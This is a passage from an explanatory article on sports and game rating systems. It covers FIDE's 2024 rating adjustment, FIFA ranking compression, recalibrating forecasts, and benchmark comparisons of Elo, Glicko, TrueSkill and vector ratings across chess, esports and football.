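He mainly blames the formula for newcomers' first ratings, which gave weak newcomers ratings that were too low even for their current strength. They then took points from established players. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their first 15 games. Newcomers who started above 2000 lost points then, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But getting a first rating became easier in 2015, and the most common starting ratings were soon between 1000 and 1199. Those newcomers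 gained the most points, and there were too few overrated newcomers to offset their gains.

A Lichess article gives a simple example of how an underrated player lowers other players' ratings. An adult rated 1900 draws with an equally strong opponent rated 1500. The formula expected the adult to score 0.92, so with K = 20 the adult loses 8.4 points despite playing at full strength. The adult is now underrated and takes points from the next opponent. Deflation spread slowly up the list this way. The number of players rated 2200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010, although the rest of the list grew enormously.

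Sonas measured the stretching by comparing groups of players against the same opponents. Players rated 1000 and 2000 are 1,000 points apart, but their results against opponents rated 1400 matched a gap of less than 600. On 1 March 2024, FIDE therefore raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a 1000 became a 1400 and a 1500 became a 1700. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*, about 350,000 players gained points. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, and it now adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to a newcomer's results, which pulls extreme first ratings toward the middle.

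Under the new scale, players rated 1900 and 1700 moved to 1940 and 1820. The gap shrank from 200 points to 120, and the favourite's expected score fell from 76.0% to 66.6%, close to the 68% that such favourites had been scoring.

Sonas simulated FIDE making the changes in January 2022 and found that they would have removed about two-thirds of the shortfall over the next two years. The rest remained mainly because ratings above 2000 hadn't changed. The test slightly favors the changes, because he had chosen the 40% using games from the same period.

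Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, also estimated the size of the adjustment, using 7.67 million games from January 2016 to April 2023. He multiplied the gap between 2000 and each lower rating by a factor that changed every month. The factor fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the period, so the stretching got steadily worse. FIDE's factor of 0.6 falls in this range, although Milvang's trend would have reached 0.55 by March 2024. After this adjustment, his fitted model gives a 200-point favourite an expected score of 0.763 when the players' average rating is 1700 and 0.749 when it is 2000, averaged over both colours. Both are close to Elo's 0.760.

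The change did not remove the cause of the deflation. Sonas thought the biggest remaining weakness was that juniors mostly play each other, so they mostly exchange points among themselves however much they improve. *FIDE rating changes* (vladchess, 2024) found that established players lost an average of three points in the seven months after the adjustment. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) reported that about 3,500 new players were joining each month and that the average rating was still falling. Neither finding proves that the forecasts have become worse again, since weak newcomers lower the average even when everyone's rating is correct. A better test is whether 200-point favourites now score 76%.

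### The FIFA ranking, which had not spread out

FIFA has used an Elo formula to rank men's national teams since 2018, with a scale of 600 points instead of 400. Szczecinski analysed 5,719 matches between June 2018 and July 2024. His results show the effect of ratings that start too close together and change slowly.

On FIFA's scale, a team needs about 1,042/K matches to remove 63% of the error in its starting rating. This number of matches is the time constant, 4s/K. K is 5 or 10 for friendlies, so a team that played only friendlies would need 104 to 208 matches. The roughly 210 teams averaged about 54 matches each over the six years. K is higher in major tournaments, but weak teams seldom qualify for them. Szczecinski found that by 2020 no team had played as many matches as its own time constant. By 2024 about 80% of teams still hadn't, and 98% hadn't played twice that many, the minimum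 he would accept for calling a ranking settled.

The ratings were still moving apart in 2024, so the gaps between them were generally smaller than the true gaps. A forecast that uses these gaps without correcting them is too cautious about favourites.

Szczecinski measured the effect by fitting the scale to 2,000 matches from November 2020 to November 2022. With his adjustment for draws, a team 470 points ahead would be ten times as likely to win as to lose if the ranking had settled and contained no noise. Noise would increase the gap needed for those odds. The fitted gap was 325 points, so a measured lead of 100 points was worth about 145. On neutral ground, using the fitted scale raises the win probability for a team with a 100-point lead from 49% to 53%.

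On the roughly 1,700 later matches, from November 2022 to July 2024, he compared two refitted forecasts with the three already described:

| Forecast | Log loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking's own implied model | 0.998 | – |
| Draw parameter and matching scale set from past results | 0.904 | 0.094 |
| Home advantage added | 0.894 | 0.010 |
| Scale fitted to past matches | 0.893 | 0.001 |
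| Draws, home advantage and scale all fitted together | 0.891 | 0.002 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in log loss from 0.998 to 0.891 comes from modelling draws. Correcting the compressed gaps improved it by only 0.001. With 1,700 matches, the standard error of a difference between forecasts this similar is about 0.002, so we can't tell from this test whether the correction helped. The evidence that the ranking was compressed comes much more from the fitted scale and the match counts than from the drop in log loss.

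In *FIFA ranking*, Szczecinski and Roatis (2022) proposed a new algorithm that was as simple as FIFA's and predicted results better. Szczecinski now thinks most of that gain came from the better forecasting model and much less from the new ratings.

### Recalibrating a forecast

A forecaster can correct either error without touching the ratings, by multiplying the gap by a constant m:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-m\,\times\,\text{gap}/400}}$$

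If m is less than 1, forecasts move toward 50%, and if it is more than 1 they move away. Sonas's 2011 result corresponds to m = 0.83. Finding the right value takes a replay of past games:

1. Record the rating gap before each game, along with the result.
2. Find the m that gives the lowest log loss on the earlier games.
3. Compare its log loss on the later games with the log loss for m = 1.
4. Refit m regularly as new results come in.

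Szczecinski recommends fitting the multiplier m instead of the scale, 400/m, because the log loss as a function of m has a single minimum, which a simple search will find. The average of gap × (S − E) is zero there. If the average is positive, favourites are doing better than forecast and m should go up.

A forecaster can also update m continuously, in the same way that Elo updates a rating:

$$m \leftarrow m + r \times \text{average of } \left[\frac{\text{gap}}{s}\,(S - E)\right]$$

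where the average covers a recent batch of games and r is a small constant. With batches of 100 matches, Szczecinski's running estimate for the FIFA ranking changed as the ratings spread out. It put the gap at which a win is ten times as likely as a loss at 358 points on average over the test period, compared with 325 from the earlier matches. With this running estimate the log loss was 0.891 instead of 0.893.

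The fit needs many games, especially if the players are evenly matched. If every game has a 200-point gap and none is drawn, estimating m with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,650 games. With 50-point gaps it takes nearly 20,000, because doubling or halving such a small gap changes the forecast only slightly. A small league could easily fit noise, and the test on later games guards against that.

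One multiplier also can't correct errors that differ between groups. Before 2024, FIDE's ratings were much more stretched below 2000 than among masters, so a single m would have made forecasts for masters too cautious. Game speed also matters. According to Sonas, players with a 500-point advantage scored about 85% in standard chess, 83% in rapid and 82% in blitz. Each group should have its own multiplier if there are enough games to estimate it.

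## Which system predicts best on the same games

A multiplier can't add information that the ratings lack. Testers find out which ratings contain the most information by having several systems forecast the same games.

Shange Tang, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin compared rating systems on eight sets of results in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*. Six cover games between people: online chess, online Go, professional men's tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, and Renju, a form of five-in-a-row. In the seventh, the competitors are AI models whose answers people compared in pairs. In the eighth, they are 27 types of deck from the digital card game Hearthstone.

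Besides Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, the comparison includes two more complicated methods. One is a vector rating, which gives each competitor eight numbers instead of one, and the other forecasts each game from the two competitors' head-to-head record. The table gives each method's log loss. Forecasting 50% for every game would give a log loss of 0.6931.

| Games | Competitors | Games per competitor | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Vector rating | Head-to-head |
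|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,013 | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 184,920 | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Go | 426,105 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
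| AI models | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

TrueSkill had the lowest loss on four datasets, Glicko on two, and Elo and the vector rating on one each. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill never differ by more than 0.014 on the same dataset. In chess, Elo improves on a coin flip by 0.054 and TrueSkill by 0.062. That difference of 0.008 is about what forecasting 64% adds to the loss when the true chance is 70%. In tennis the three are within 0.003 of each other, which is about what forecasting 66% adds for the same true chance. Loss varies much more between games, with all three systems below 0.59 on StarCraft and above 0.67 on Scrabble.

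The ranking of the three systems is weak evidence about how they perform in practice, because none of them ran in its usual form. Elo's K shrank as the whole pool played more games, so a player who joined late had the same small K as everyone else. Glicko and TrueSkill lacked the step that increases the uncertainty in a player's rating over time, so the ratings of regular players gradually almost stopped changing.

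### Do real games fit the Bradley-Terry model?

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one fixed number per player determines every win probability. Tang and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each set of results in half and estimating ratings from one half. They then fitted new ratings to the other half twice, once with the earlier ratings as extra information and once without. If the model is right, the earlier ratings should improve the fit no more than chance would.

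Their measure of improvement would exceed 12 by chance about once in a hundred tries. It was 37 for tennis, 2,020 for chess and 193,411 for Go. The Hearthstone decks and the AI models passed this test, so the researchers ran a second test, designed to detect competitors who beat each other in a circle, and both failed.

The algebra of the original test casts doubt on these figures. The new ratings can already account for any multiple of the difference between two players' earlier ratings, so the earlier ratings add only their sum. The researchers had randomized which player was listed first, so the sum can't show which of the two will win. An exact calculation should therefore have found almost no improvement in any game, whether or not the model was right. The values were probably large because the computer hadn't finished fitting thousands of ratings. This would also explain why the two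 smallest pools, which are the easiest to fit, passed.

A further test in the same study avoids this problem by using each player's Elo rating just before the game, which changes over time and so can't be absorbed into a fixed number. Renju and StarCraft passed with a very small K of about 2, but all eight sets failed with a K of about 14. So the fixed model does fail, but for games between people the reason may be that players improve and decline, which Elo allows for by continuing to update.

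A wrong model distorts forecasts most for pairs who have never met. In an example that Tang and colleagues invented, A beats C 70% of the time, C beats D 51% of the time, and B beats D 99% of the time. No other pairings connect A and B. Elo rates B 644 points above A and gives B a 98% chance of beating A, but in the example A would win 60% of their games. A would also beat D 99% of the time, but the results through C don't show this.

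### Strengths that run in a circle

Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, everyone wins half their games, so all three end up with the same Elo rating. Elo then forecasts 50% for every game and has a log loss of 0.693, compared with 0.611 for someone who knew the true probabilities.

Multi-dimensional Elo (mElo) can represent a cycle like this. A team that included Thore Graepel, one of TrueSkill's designers, published it in 2018. In its simplest form, each player has two numbers, u and v, and the forecast is

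$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A v_B - u_B v_A)}}$$

If A has the pair (0.99, 0), B has (−0.49, 0.86) and C has (−0.49, −0.86), the term in brackets for A against B is 0.99 × 0.86 = 0.85, which gives A a 70% chance of winning. The same calculation gives B a 70% chance against C, and C a 70% chance against A. If we plot the pairs as arrows from a central point, they are a third of a turn apart, and each player is the favourite against the next one counterclockwise.

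The formula also includes ordinary Elo as a special case. If every player's v is 1, the term in brackets becomes u_A − u_B, a rating gap. With more pairs of numbers per player, the formula can therefore represent general skill and several cycles at once. The vector rating in the table uses four pairs.

Despite this flexibility, the vector rating did worse than plain Elo in five of the eight sets. It beat Elo by 0.0004 in chess and 0.007 in Go, but TrueSkill did better than both in those two games. The Hearthstone decks were the only set where it beat every system that uses a single rating.

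### Why one number per player usually wins

A method's average loss is the loss it would have had with the best fixed numbers, chosen in hindsight, plus the extra loss from making forecasts while still learning those numbers. Tang and colleagues call this extra loss regret. A more flexible method has a lower loss in hindsight but more numbers to learn.

From 190,230 tennis matches, Elo estimates 7,245 ratings and the vector rating estimates 57,960 numbers. A head-to-head table has 26 million entries, one for each pair of players, so most stay empty. To avoid extreme forecasts based on a few meetings, the researchers started every pair with an imaginary record of five wins each. A player who had won all three previous meetings therefore got only a 62% chance in the next one.

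The 27 Hearthstone decks need 27 ratings, 216 vector numbers or 351 head-to-head entries, depending on the model. The data has 62,453 games, an average of 178 for each pair of decks, and with that many, even the head-to-head table beat Elo. This shows that a more complex model can be worthwhile when each pair has many games, but not how to forecast games between people, who rarely play the same opponent 178 times.

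If K shrinks on a suitable schedule, Elo's average extra error per game from having to learn the ratings is also guaranteed to fall at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of players to games. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and players' strengths change. The researchers had no such guarantee for the vector rating.

They also simulated players who had a clear order of strength but didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. In one version, the stronger player won 60% of the time however large the difference in strength. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, Elo forecast better than the vector rating. With the same number of games among 100 players, the more flexible methods could overtake Elo. Real data followed the same pattern. When the researchers kept only the 480 Go players with at least 5,000 games, the vector rating forecast better than Elo.

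A large number of games isn't enough by itself for a vector rating to beat Elo, though. The AI models averaged more than 23,000 comparisons each, yet the vector rating did no better. Even the best vector ratings chosen in hindsight fitted those results hardly any better than single-number ratings did, so there was little for the extra numbers to capture.

### Faults in multi-dimensional Elo

*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) suggests that mElo has also done poorly because people have been running it incorrectly. In Elo, no game can move a rating by more than K points, but in mElo the size of an update grows with the size of the opponent's numbers.

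In the guide's example, player y has the pair (x, 0), player z has (0, x), and y wins 60% of their games. With step size η, a win for y multiplies a small x by about 1 + η/2, and a loss multiplies it by about 1 − η/2. At η = 0.9, these factors are 1.45 and 0.55. Over many games, x shrinks by an average of 1.6% a game, so the forecast drifts toward 50% and stays there. To fix this, the guide scales each step by the size of the two players' numbers.

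This fault is serious only when the step size is large. By the guide's formula, a step size of 0.9 hides any true advantage below 62%, but a step size of 0.1 hides only advantages below 51.3%.

Elo can start every player at 1500, but mElo needs random starting vectors, because if all players start with the same vector, their ratings can never use more than two dimensions. Tang and colleagues used random starting values and tuned the step size, so mistakes in these settings probably don't explain much of the difference they found.

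The guide's mathematics supports the explanation based on regret. The guide gives a condition for when a player's results are enough to determine their vector, given the opponents' vectors. An ordinary rating needs at least one win and one loss, but by this condition a vector of eight numbers needs at least nine results against at least eight different opponents, and those results must also point in enough different directions. Many players in open tournaments play only one or two games.

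Vector ratings are also hard to publish. Rotating every player's vector by the same angle doesn't change any forecast, so two statisticians who start from different random values will probably get different ratings from the same games. A federation therefore couldn't award a title for reaching a particular number.

### Glicko-2 and the esports benchmark

Tang's comparison left out Glicko-2. In *EsportsBench*, Thorrez tested Glicko-2 and ten other systems on professional and amateur matches in 20 video games. He tuned each system on earlier matches and scored it on matches from the year ending in March 2024. Every system forecast a whole week's matches before it received any of their results.

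Eleven of the games are contests between individuals. The table gives the log loss for six of them, and the last row gives the average for all eleven.

| Game | Matches scored | Elo | Glicko | Glicko-2 | TrueSkill | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 22,343 | 0.4230 | 0.4142 | 0.4135 | 0.4183 | 0.4225 |
| WarCraft III | 9,897 | 0.4735 | 0.4621 | 0.4620 | 0.4675 | 0.4730 |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | 19,482 | 0.5353 | 0.5231 | 0.5229 | 0.5297 | 0.5356 |
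| Tekken | 13,772 | 0.6129 | 0.6060 | 0.6060 | 0.6080 | 0.6130 |
| Tetris | 1,401 | 0.6078 | 0.6073 | 0.6074 | 0.6088 | 0.6102 |
| FIFA (video game) | 9,168 | 0.6624 | 0.6613 | 0.6613 | 0.6619 | 0.6625 |
| Average of eleven games | | 0.5881 | 0.5817 | 0.5816 | 0.5842 | 0.5882 |

Glicko-2 had a lower log loss than both Elo and TrueSkill in all 20 games, but the gains were modest. Averaged across the games, it picked the winner 66.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for Elo. TrueSkill's average log loss was 0.0055 lower than Elo's, which is also a modest gain. Its advantage in the Halo 2 test was similarly modest, at about one percentage point, though *Skill Issues* (2024) describes it as substantial.

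Glicko-2 was barely better than Glicko. The two had the same log loss, to four decimals, in 12 games. Glicko-2 was ahead in six and Glicko in two, and the largest difference was 0.0007, in StarCraft II. Glicko-2's volatility can hardly adjust unless players have many matches in each rating period. In Stephenson's test on Australian football, where teams play once a week, every team's volatility was still between 0.148 and 0.154 after two seasons. In the same test, Glicko-2 picked the wrong winner in 49 of 196 matches, and Stephenson's own system in 47.

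The design of the esports test favoured the Glicko systems in two ways. They processed each week's matches as a single batch, while the other systems took matches one at a time, even though the data doesn't reliably record the order of matches played on the same day. Elo also used the same K for everyone, although many competitors appear only a few times. A higher K for newcomers might have reduced the gap.

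Thorrez and Tang's team both used StarCraft results from the fan site Aligulac, but TrueSkill's loss was 0.012 higher than Elo's in Tang's study and 0.005 lower in Thorrez's. Tang's team averaged the loss from the first game onward, while Thorrez scored only the last year, after 13 years of results. Tang's version of TrueSkill also never widened its uncertainty about players' skill, which probably made its predictions worse for professionals whose strength changes over a long career.

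### Tennis models

In 2016, the statistician Stephanie Kovalchik compared Elo with other ways of forecasting tennis matches. According to Thorrez, these included regressions on facts about the players, bookmakers' odds, and point-based models, which build a match forecast from the chances of winning single points. Her comparison therefore tested whether a rating based only on results could compete with methods that use other information. Tang's tennis test is narrower because all five of its methods use only wins and losses.

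Later tennis researchers also tried to improve Elo itself. Martin Ingram (2021) used Bayesian statistics to derive a version that assumes every player's rating is equally uncertain. Hua and colleagues (2023) instead tracked each player's uncertainty and adjusted for the court surface. Thorrez included both in his benchmark of 20 video games, but without the surface adjustment, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much that adjustment helps in tennis. The two versions had average losses of 0.6045 and 0.6049, better than Elo's 0.6083 but worse than TrueSkill's 0.6028 and Glicko-2's 0.6004.

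### The Kaggle chess contests

Apart from the head-to-head records, the systems so far update ratings after each game or batch of games and don't use the old results again. The chess contests that Sonas ran on Kaggle let entrants use all the past results however they liked.

For the 2010 contest, teams received about 65,000 games between some 8,000 players and had to forecast about 8,000 games from the following five months. During the contest, teams could see their scores on a fifth of those games, and the rest decided the winner. The scoring compared each player's predicted and actual total for each month. *The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* (Sonas, 2011) reports that there were 258 teams and that the Elo benchmark came 141st.

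The winner, Yannis Sismanis, kept the logistic curve and one rating per player, and added about 35 points for having the white pieces. He made two main changes:

- **Recent games count more.** The weight of a game is the square of how far through the record it falls, so a game from month 50 of 100 counts a quarter as much as one from month 100.
- **Ratings are pulled toward opponents' ratings.** Tournament players mostly meet people of similar strength, so a player's opponents are evidence about the player. Someone with few games stays close to the average of their opponents.

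Sismanis's program went through all the games about 50 times to find the ratings that fitted best. He thought his main advantage was avoiding overfitting, or mistaking luck in a small sample for skill. Many teams that led on the public fifth of the games did much worse on the rest.

The 2011 contest was far larger, with about 1.84 million games for training and 88,000 to forecast, and it scored every game separately. Tim Salimans won the main prize with a method inspired by TrueSkill and by the top two entries from 2010. An entrant called Sami came second by estimating the rating difference separately for each pair of players, arguing that "a rating is a weak predictor". Sami pointed out that Alexei Shirov had never beaten Garry Kasparov, although their ratings were close. Elo came 80th of 189 teams.

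Some entrants inferred results from the list of games they had to forecast. In a Swiss tournament, players meet opponents with similar scores, so a player who faced unusually strong opposition had probably been winning. In a report on the contest, *Sonas: The Deloitte/FIDE Chess Rating Challenge* (2011), Sonas called this loophole a big flaw in his design, but found that the winners' systems were still the best without this information.

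To check this, Sonas had the leaders forecast 112,837 games from the next three months, without the loophole. Averaging the forecasts from Salimans and from the team of Jason Tigg and David Clague gave the best result, a log loss of 0.571, compared with 0.592 for Elo (both converted from Sonas's base-10 figures). The difference of 0.021 is about how much log loss rises, on average, when a system forecasts 60% and the true chance is 70%. It is also more than twice the largest difference between Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in Tang's chess data. However, Sonas doesn't show how much of the gain came from better ratings and how much from averaging two good forecasts.

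Sonas also asked three of the leading teams about the 2011 Candidates matches. All three thought Alexander Grischuk was underrated by about 20 points and Boris Gelfand was overrated. On average, they put the odds against Gelfand winning the event at 35 to 1, while the odds based on Elo ratings were 28 to 1. Gelfand won, beating Grischuk in the final. As Sonas says, one small event is very little evidence about which system is more accurate.

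### Glicko-boost and the practical prize

The 2011 contest also had a prize for a system simple enough for FIDE to use. Glickman entered Glicko-boost, which adds three main features to Glicko:

- White gets 30 extra rating points in every forecast.
- The system calculates each month twice. In the second calculation, it starts again from each player's old rating but uses the opponents' new ones, so losing to someone who had a very good month costs less.
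- If a player scores much better than expected, by more than 1.96 standard deviations, the system increases their RD and calculates the month again.

In Glickman's worked example, a player rated 2075 with an RD of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated 2250 to 2300. The boost raises the RD to 153 and gives a new rating of 2330, compared with 2265 without it. The boost does the same job as Glicko-2's volatility, but it works immediately and keeps no record of earlier months. Since only good results trigger it, players can't inflate their RD by losing on purpose, as they did with volatility in Pokémon Go.

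Glickman left some features out of the version he entered, even though they made the forecasts slightly better. One was a boost after very bad months as well as very good ones, which he dropped because he thought speeding up a player's decline would be a political mistake. Another gave stronger players a larger RD at the start, which made no sense to him because strong players' results are usually steadier.

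Stephenson won the practical prize with another extension of Glicko. The variant he later published pulls a player's rating 2% of the way toward opponents' ratings for each month the player competes, a milder form of Sismanis's idea. The table shows Stephenson's scores on his held-out 2007 games, converted to log loss.

| System | Log loss, 2007 games |
|---|---|
| Elo with FIDE's K-factors at the time | 0.6264 |
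| Elo with K = 27 for everyone | 0.6247 |
| FIDE's K-factors, plus 5 for players with 30 or more games | 0.6242 |
| Glicko | 0.6240 |
| Stephenson's system | 0.6230 |

Adding 5 to FIDE's K-factors achieved more than 90% of the improvement gained by switching to Glicko. Stephenson recommended that FIDE make this change and also introduce a second, non-Elo rating. FIDE later raised K from 15 to 20 for most established players, but its official ratings still use Elo.

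## Team sports and team games: line-ups, few matches and luck

A chess player can play a hundred rated games in a year. An American football team plays 17, then changes part of its squad before the next season. The team's rating therefore rests on fewer results, and some of them come from a line-up that has since changed.

### Too few matches

With K = 20, the value FiveThirtyEight used for American football, Elo takes 4s/K games (about 35, or about two seasons) to remove 63% of a rating error. A team that starts a season 100 points stronger than its rating is still underrated by about 61 points when the season ends.

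A higher K would make ratings react faster, but a season provides little information about a team's strength. A team with an even chance in each of its 17 games wins 8.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A difference of 2.1 wins due to luck, in either direction, corresponds to 84 rating points on the Elo curve.

Rating systems usually apply regression towards the mean between seasons, moving every rating part of the way back to the average. Last season's top team was probably lucky as well as good, and transfers and retirements make its old results less relevant. If a team finishes 200 points above average and keeps 60% of that lead, it starts the next season 120 points above average, and its expected score against an average opponent drops from 0.760 to 0.666.

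Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, applied this method, borrowed from FiveThirtyEight, to the American football seasons from 2009 to 2017. They got the best results with a setting of 60% for ratings that forecast winning margins and 70% for ratings that forecast total points. It is unclear from their wording whether a team keeps or loses that share of its lead. If it loses 60%, the 200-point lead shrinks to 80 points and the expected score falls to 0.613.

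A Glicko system can instead leave the rating unchanged and increase the rating deviation (RD), which measures how uncertain the rating is. Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, add 16 points to the RD of every first-division football club between seasons, and 34 points in second divisions, where squads change more. For a leading club, this typically raises the RD from about 54 to 70, so the first results of the new season move the rating about 1.7 times as far.

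They tested the model on 311,152 club matches from seasons that began in 2021 or later. Removing the seasonal increase raised the log loss by 0.0013, compared with 0.0097 for removing home advantage, so the increase helps only a little. They average the log losses of three yes-or-no forecasts (home win, draw and away win), so these figures aren't on the same scale as the football figures in earlier sections.

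Matches between leagues are scarcer still. Only about 3% of the club matches in the study were international, and domestic matches can't show whether one league is stronger than another. The comparison Elo system gave every club the same starting rating. Its log loss was higher than that of the study's model by 0.006 in domestic matches and by 0.043 in international ones. Removing the separate starting level for each league from the study's model raised its international log loss by 0.044, enough to account for the whole gap.

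### Squads that change

Regression towards the mean applies the same correction to every team, whether a club kept its squad or sold its best striker. Elo ratings reflect such transfers only through the results that follow. The same is true during the season when players are injured or a coach rests the regulars before a bigger match.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin's forecasts may show ratings lagging behind changes in line-ups. In 160 international matches, Ukrainian clubs scored 0.082 less per match than forecast, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Many players had left Ukraine since 2022, and the clubs had to play their home matches abroad. Saudi clubs, which began signing stars in 2023, scored 0.051 more than forecast in 196 matches. The standard error from luck is about 0.44/√n, which gives 0.035 for the Ukrainian clubs and 0.031 for the Saudi ones. The Ukrainian shortfall is more than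 two standard errors, but luck alone would put about six of the 142 leagues in the comparison that far from their forecasts. The lag is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

One remedy is to rate the players and forecast from the line-up. *Predicting match outcomes in association football using team ratings and player ratings* (Arntzen and Hvattum, 2021) compares Elo ratings for teams with the average plus-minus rating of the eleven starting players. Plus-minus ratings are based on how a player's team fares while that player is on the pitch. The two methods forecast about equally well, and forecasts that used both were significantly better than either alone.

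Estimated market value is another way to measure a squad. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, Csurilla and Csató (2026) compared Elo ratings on 1 September with squad values from Transfermarkt, a website whose users estimate what players are worth. They forecast 600 matches over two seasons of the Champions League and Europa League, European football's top two club competitions, without updating either measure during the season.

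| Forecast | Log loss | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of each result | 1.029 | 51.0% |
| Elo | 0.932 | 55.8% |
| Squad values | 0.928 | 57.7% |
| Average of the Elo and squad-value forecasts | 0.923 | 56.8% |

The difference between Elo and squad values could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two gave a small but statistically significant improvement over Elo on the ranked probability score, but no significant improvement over squad values alone. The test provides little evidence about transfers, because Csurilla and Csató used each club's value from the previous season, and neither measure fully reflected the summer's signings.

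### Turning player ratings into a team rating

Players keep their individual ratings when they change teams, but a forecaster must then combine five or eleven ratings into one team rating. TrueSkill adds them, and other systems average them. A team's strength might instead depend only on its best or weakest player.

The rules can disagree about who will win. Suppose one team has a star rated 1900 and four players rated 1500, and the other has five players rated 1600. The sum and the weakest-player rule both favour the second team by 100 points, and the average favours it by 20, but the best-player rule favours the first team by 300. With equal team sizes, the sum and the average always pick the same winner, so counting correct picks can't show which gives more accurate probabilities. In this example, on Elo's 400-point scale, the sum gives the second team a 64% chance and the average gives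 it 53%.

Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games*, tested the sum, the best player and the weakest player, and left out the average because it picks the same winners as the sum. They replayed matches in date order from two games with teams of five, the strategy game League of Legends and the shooter Counter-Strike. These are the shares of correct picks over all players:

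| Game and system | Sum | Best player | Weakest player |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Legends, Elo | 49.2% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| League of Legends, Glicko | 49.3% | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| League of Legends, TrueSkill | 49.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Counter-Strike, Elo | 64.7% | 64.3% | 60.8% |
| Counter-Strike, Glicko | 59.1% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Counter-Strike, TrueSkill | 64.3% | 62.7% | 59.7% |

The paper concludes that a team's best player mostly determines how it performs, but its table doesn't support that well. The League of Legends data has about 52,000 matches and 324,000 players, who played an average of 1.6 matches each. The ratings were therefore based on very little information, and every rule predicted about as well as a coin flip. The Counter-Strike data averages 53 matches per player, and there adding up the players' ratings predicted as well as using only the best player's rating, or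 better.

They also tested the systems on PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a game in which many pairs of players fight until one pair survives. The best-player rule ranked the pairs slightly better than the sum did under all three systems, by 0.5 to 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. One strong survivor can win the match for a pair, so which rule works best may depend on the game.

Dehpanah and colleagues selected the "best players" in League of Legends by their latest ratings, then scored forecasts of those players' first ten games. The best-player rule was right 76% to 78% of the time and the sum of players' ratings 59% to 61%, the most striking result in the rule's favour. But people usually end up with high ratings by winning, so the selection favoured players who had won those games.

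Some Counter-Strike ranking systems let a team keep its rating as long as three of its five players stay. *Skill Issues* (2024) instead tested whether it is better to rate the team or its members. It ran TrueSkill on 9,929 professional and semi-professional matches from 2017 to 2022, once with a rating for each team and once with a rating for each player.

The researchers split the matches at random into halves, trained each system on up to 2,000 matches from one half and counted its correct predictions on the other. They repeated this 100 times for each setting. In one version they drew the training matches at random. In another, a program selected one match from every 25 drawn at random, giving priority to even matches between teams that had rarely come up.

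| System | Random training matches | Chosen training matches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past matches won | 61.9% | 61.3% |
| Elo, one rating per team | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Glicko-2, one rating per team | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| TrueSkill, one rating per team | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| TrueSkill, one rating per player | 61.8% | 64.1% |

Rating individual players was best by one percentage point when the program chose the training matches, and worst when it didn't. The second column is closer to what a forecaster faces, because professional schedules aren't designed to train rating systems. Rating each player also means estimating far more ratings from the same 2,000 matches. However, the random split ignored dates, so a system could be trained on matches from 2022 and then forecast one from 2017. Player ratings should help most just after a transfer, which this design couldn't test.

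Adding up players' ratings also ignores how well the players combine. In football, Bransen and Van Haaren suggested that chemistry between teammates matters more than how a player performed for another club, according to the review *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024).

### Ratings against bookmakers

Bookmakers can account for injuries, line-ups and the weather, and they lose money when their odds are wrong, so their odds are the hardest standard for a rating system to meet.

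*Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football* (Hvattum and Arntzen, 2010) uses a regression to turn the gap between two teams' Elo ratings into probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. A second version also takes the margin of victory into account. Kendall (2012) summarises the results for the eight seasons from 2000–01 to 2007–08. Both versions did better than random picks, the past frequencies of each result, and two regression models from earlier research, but significantly worse than forecasts from the bookmakers' average odds and from their highest odds.

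Moreland and Superdock compared ratings with betting lines in American football. They gave each team a separate rating for every possible handicap, such as having to win by more than three points or more than seven. The forecast margin is the handicap at which the model gives each team an even chance. In the years they could compare, their average error was slightly larger than that of the Las Vegas lines. They attribute the difference to injuries, weather and personnel changes, which their model leaves out. They also seem to have chosen the model's settings on the same seasons, so the gap would probably be a little wider on new games.

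Ratings predict less accurately than the betting odds, but the gap is small given that they use only scores and venues. Adding a second source of information narrows it more reliably than refining the rating formula. Shelopugin and Sirotkin built a separate model that forecasts goals from 52 facts about a match, such as recent goals, days of rest and the competition. Over all club matches it was about as accurate as their rating system, although its log loss in international matches was about 0.009 higher. Averaging the two sets of probabilities reduced the log loss over all club matches by 0.0034, nearly half of their rating system's improvement over Elo.

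### What one World Cup can prove

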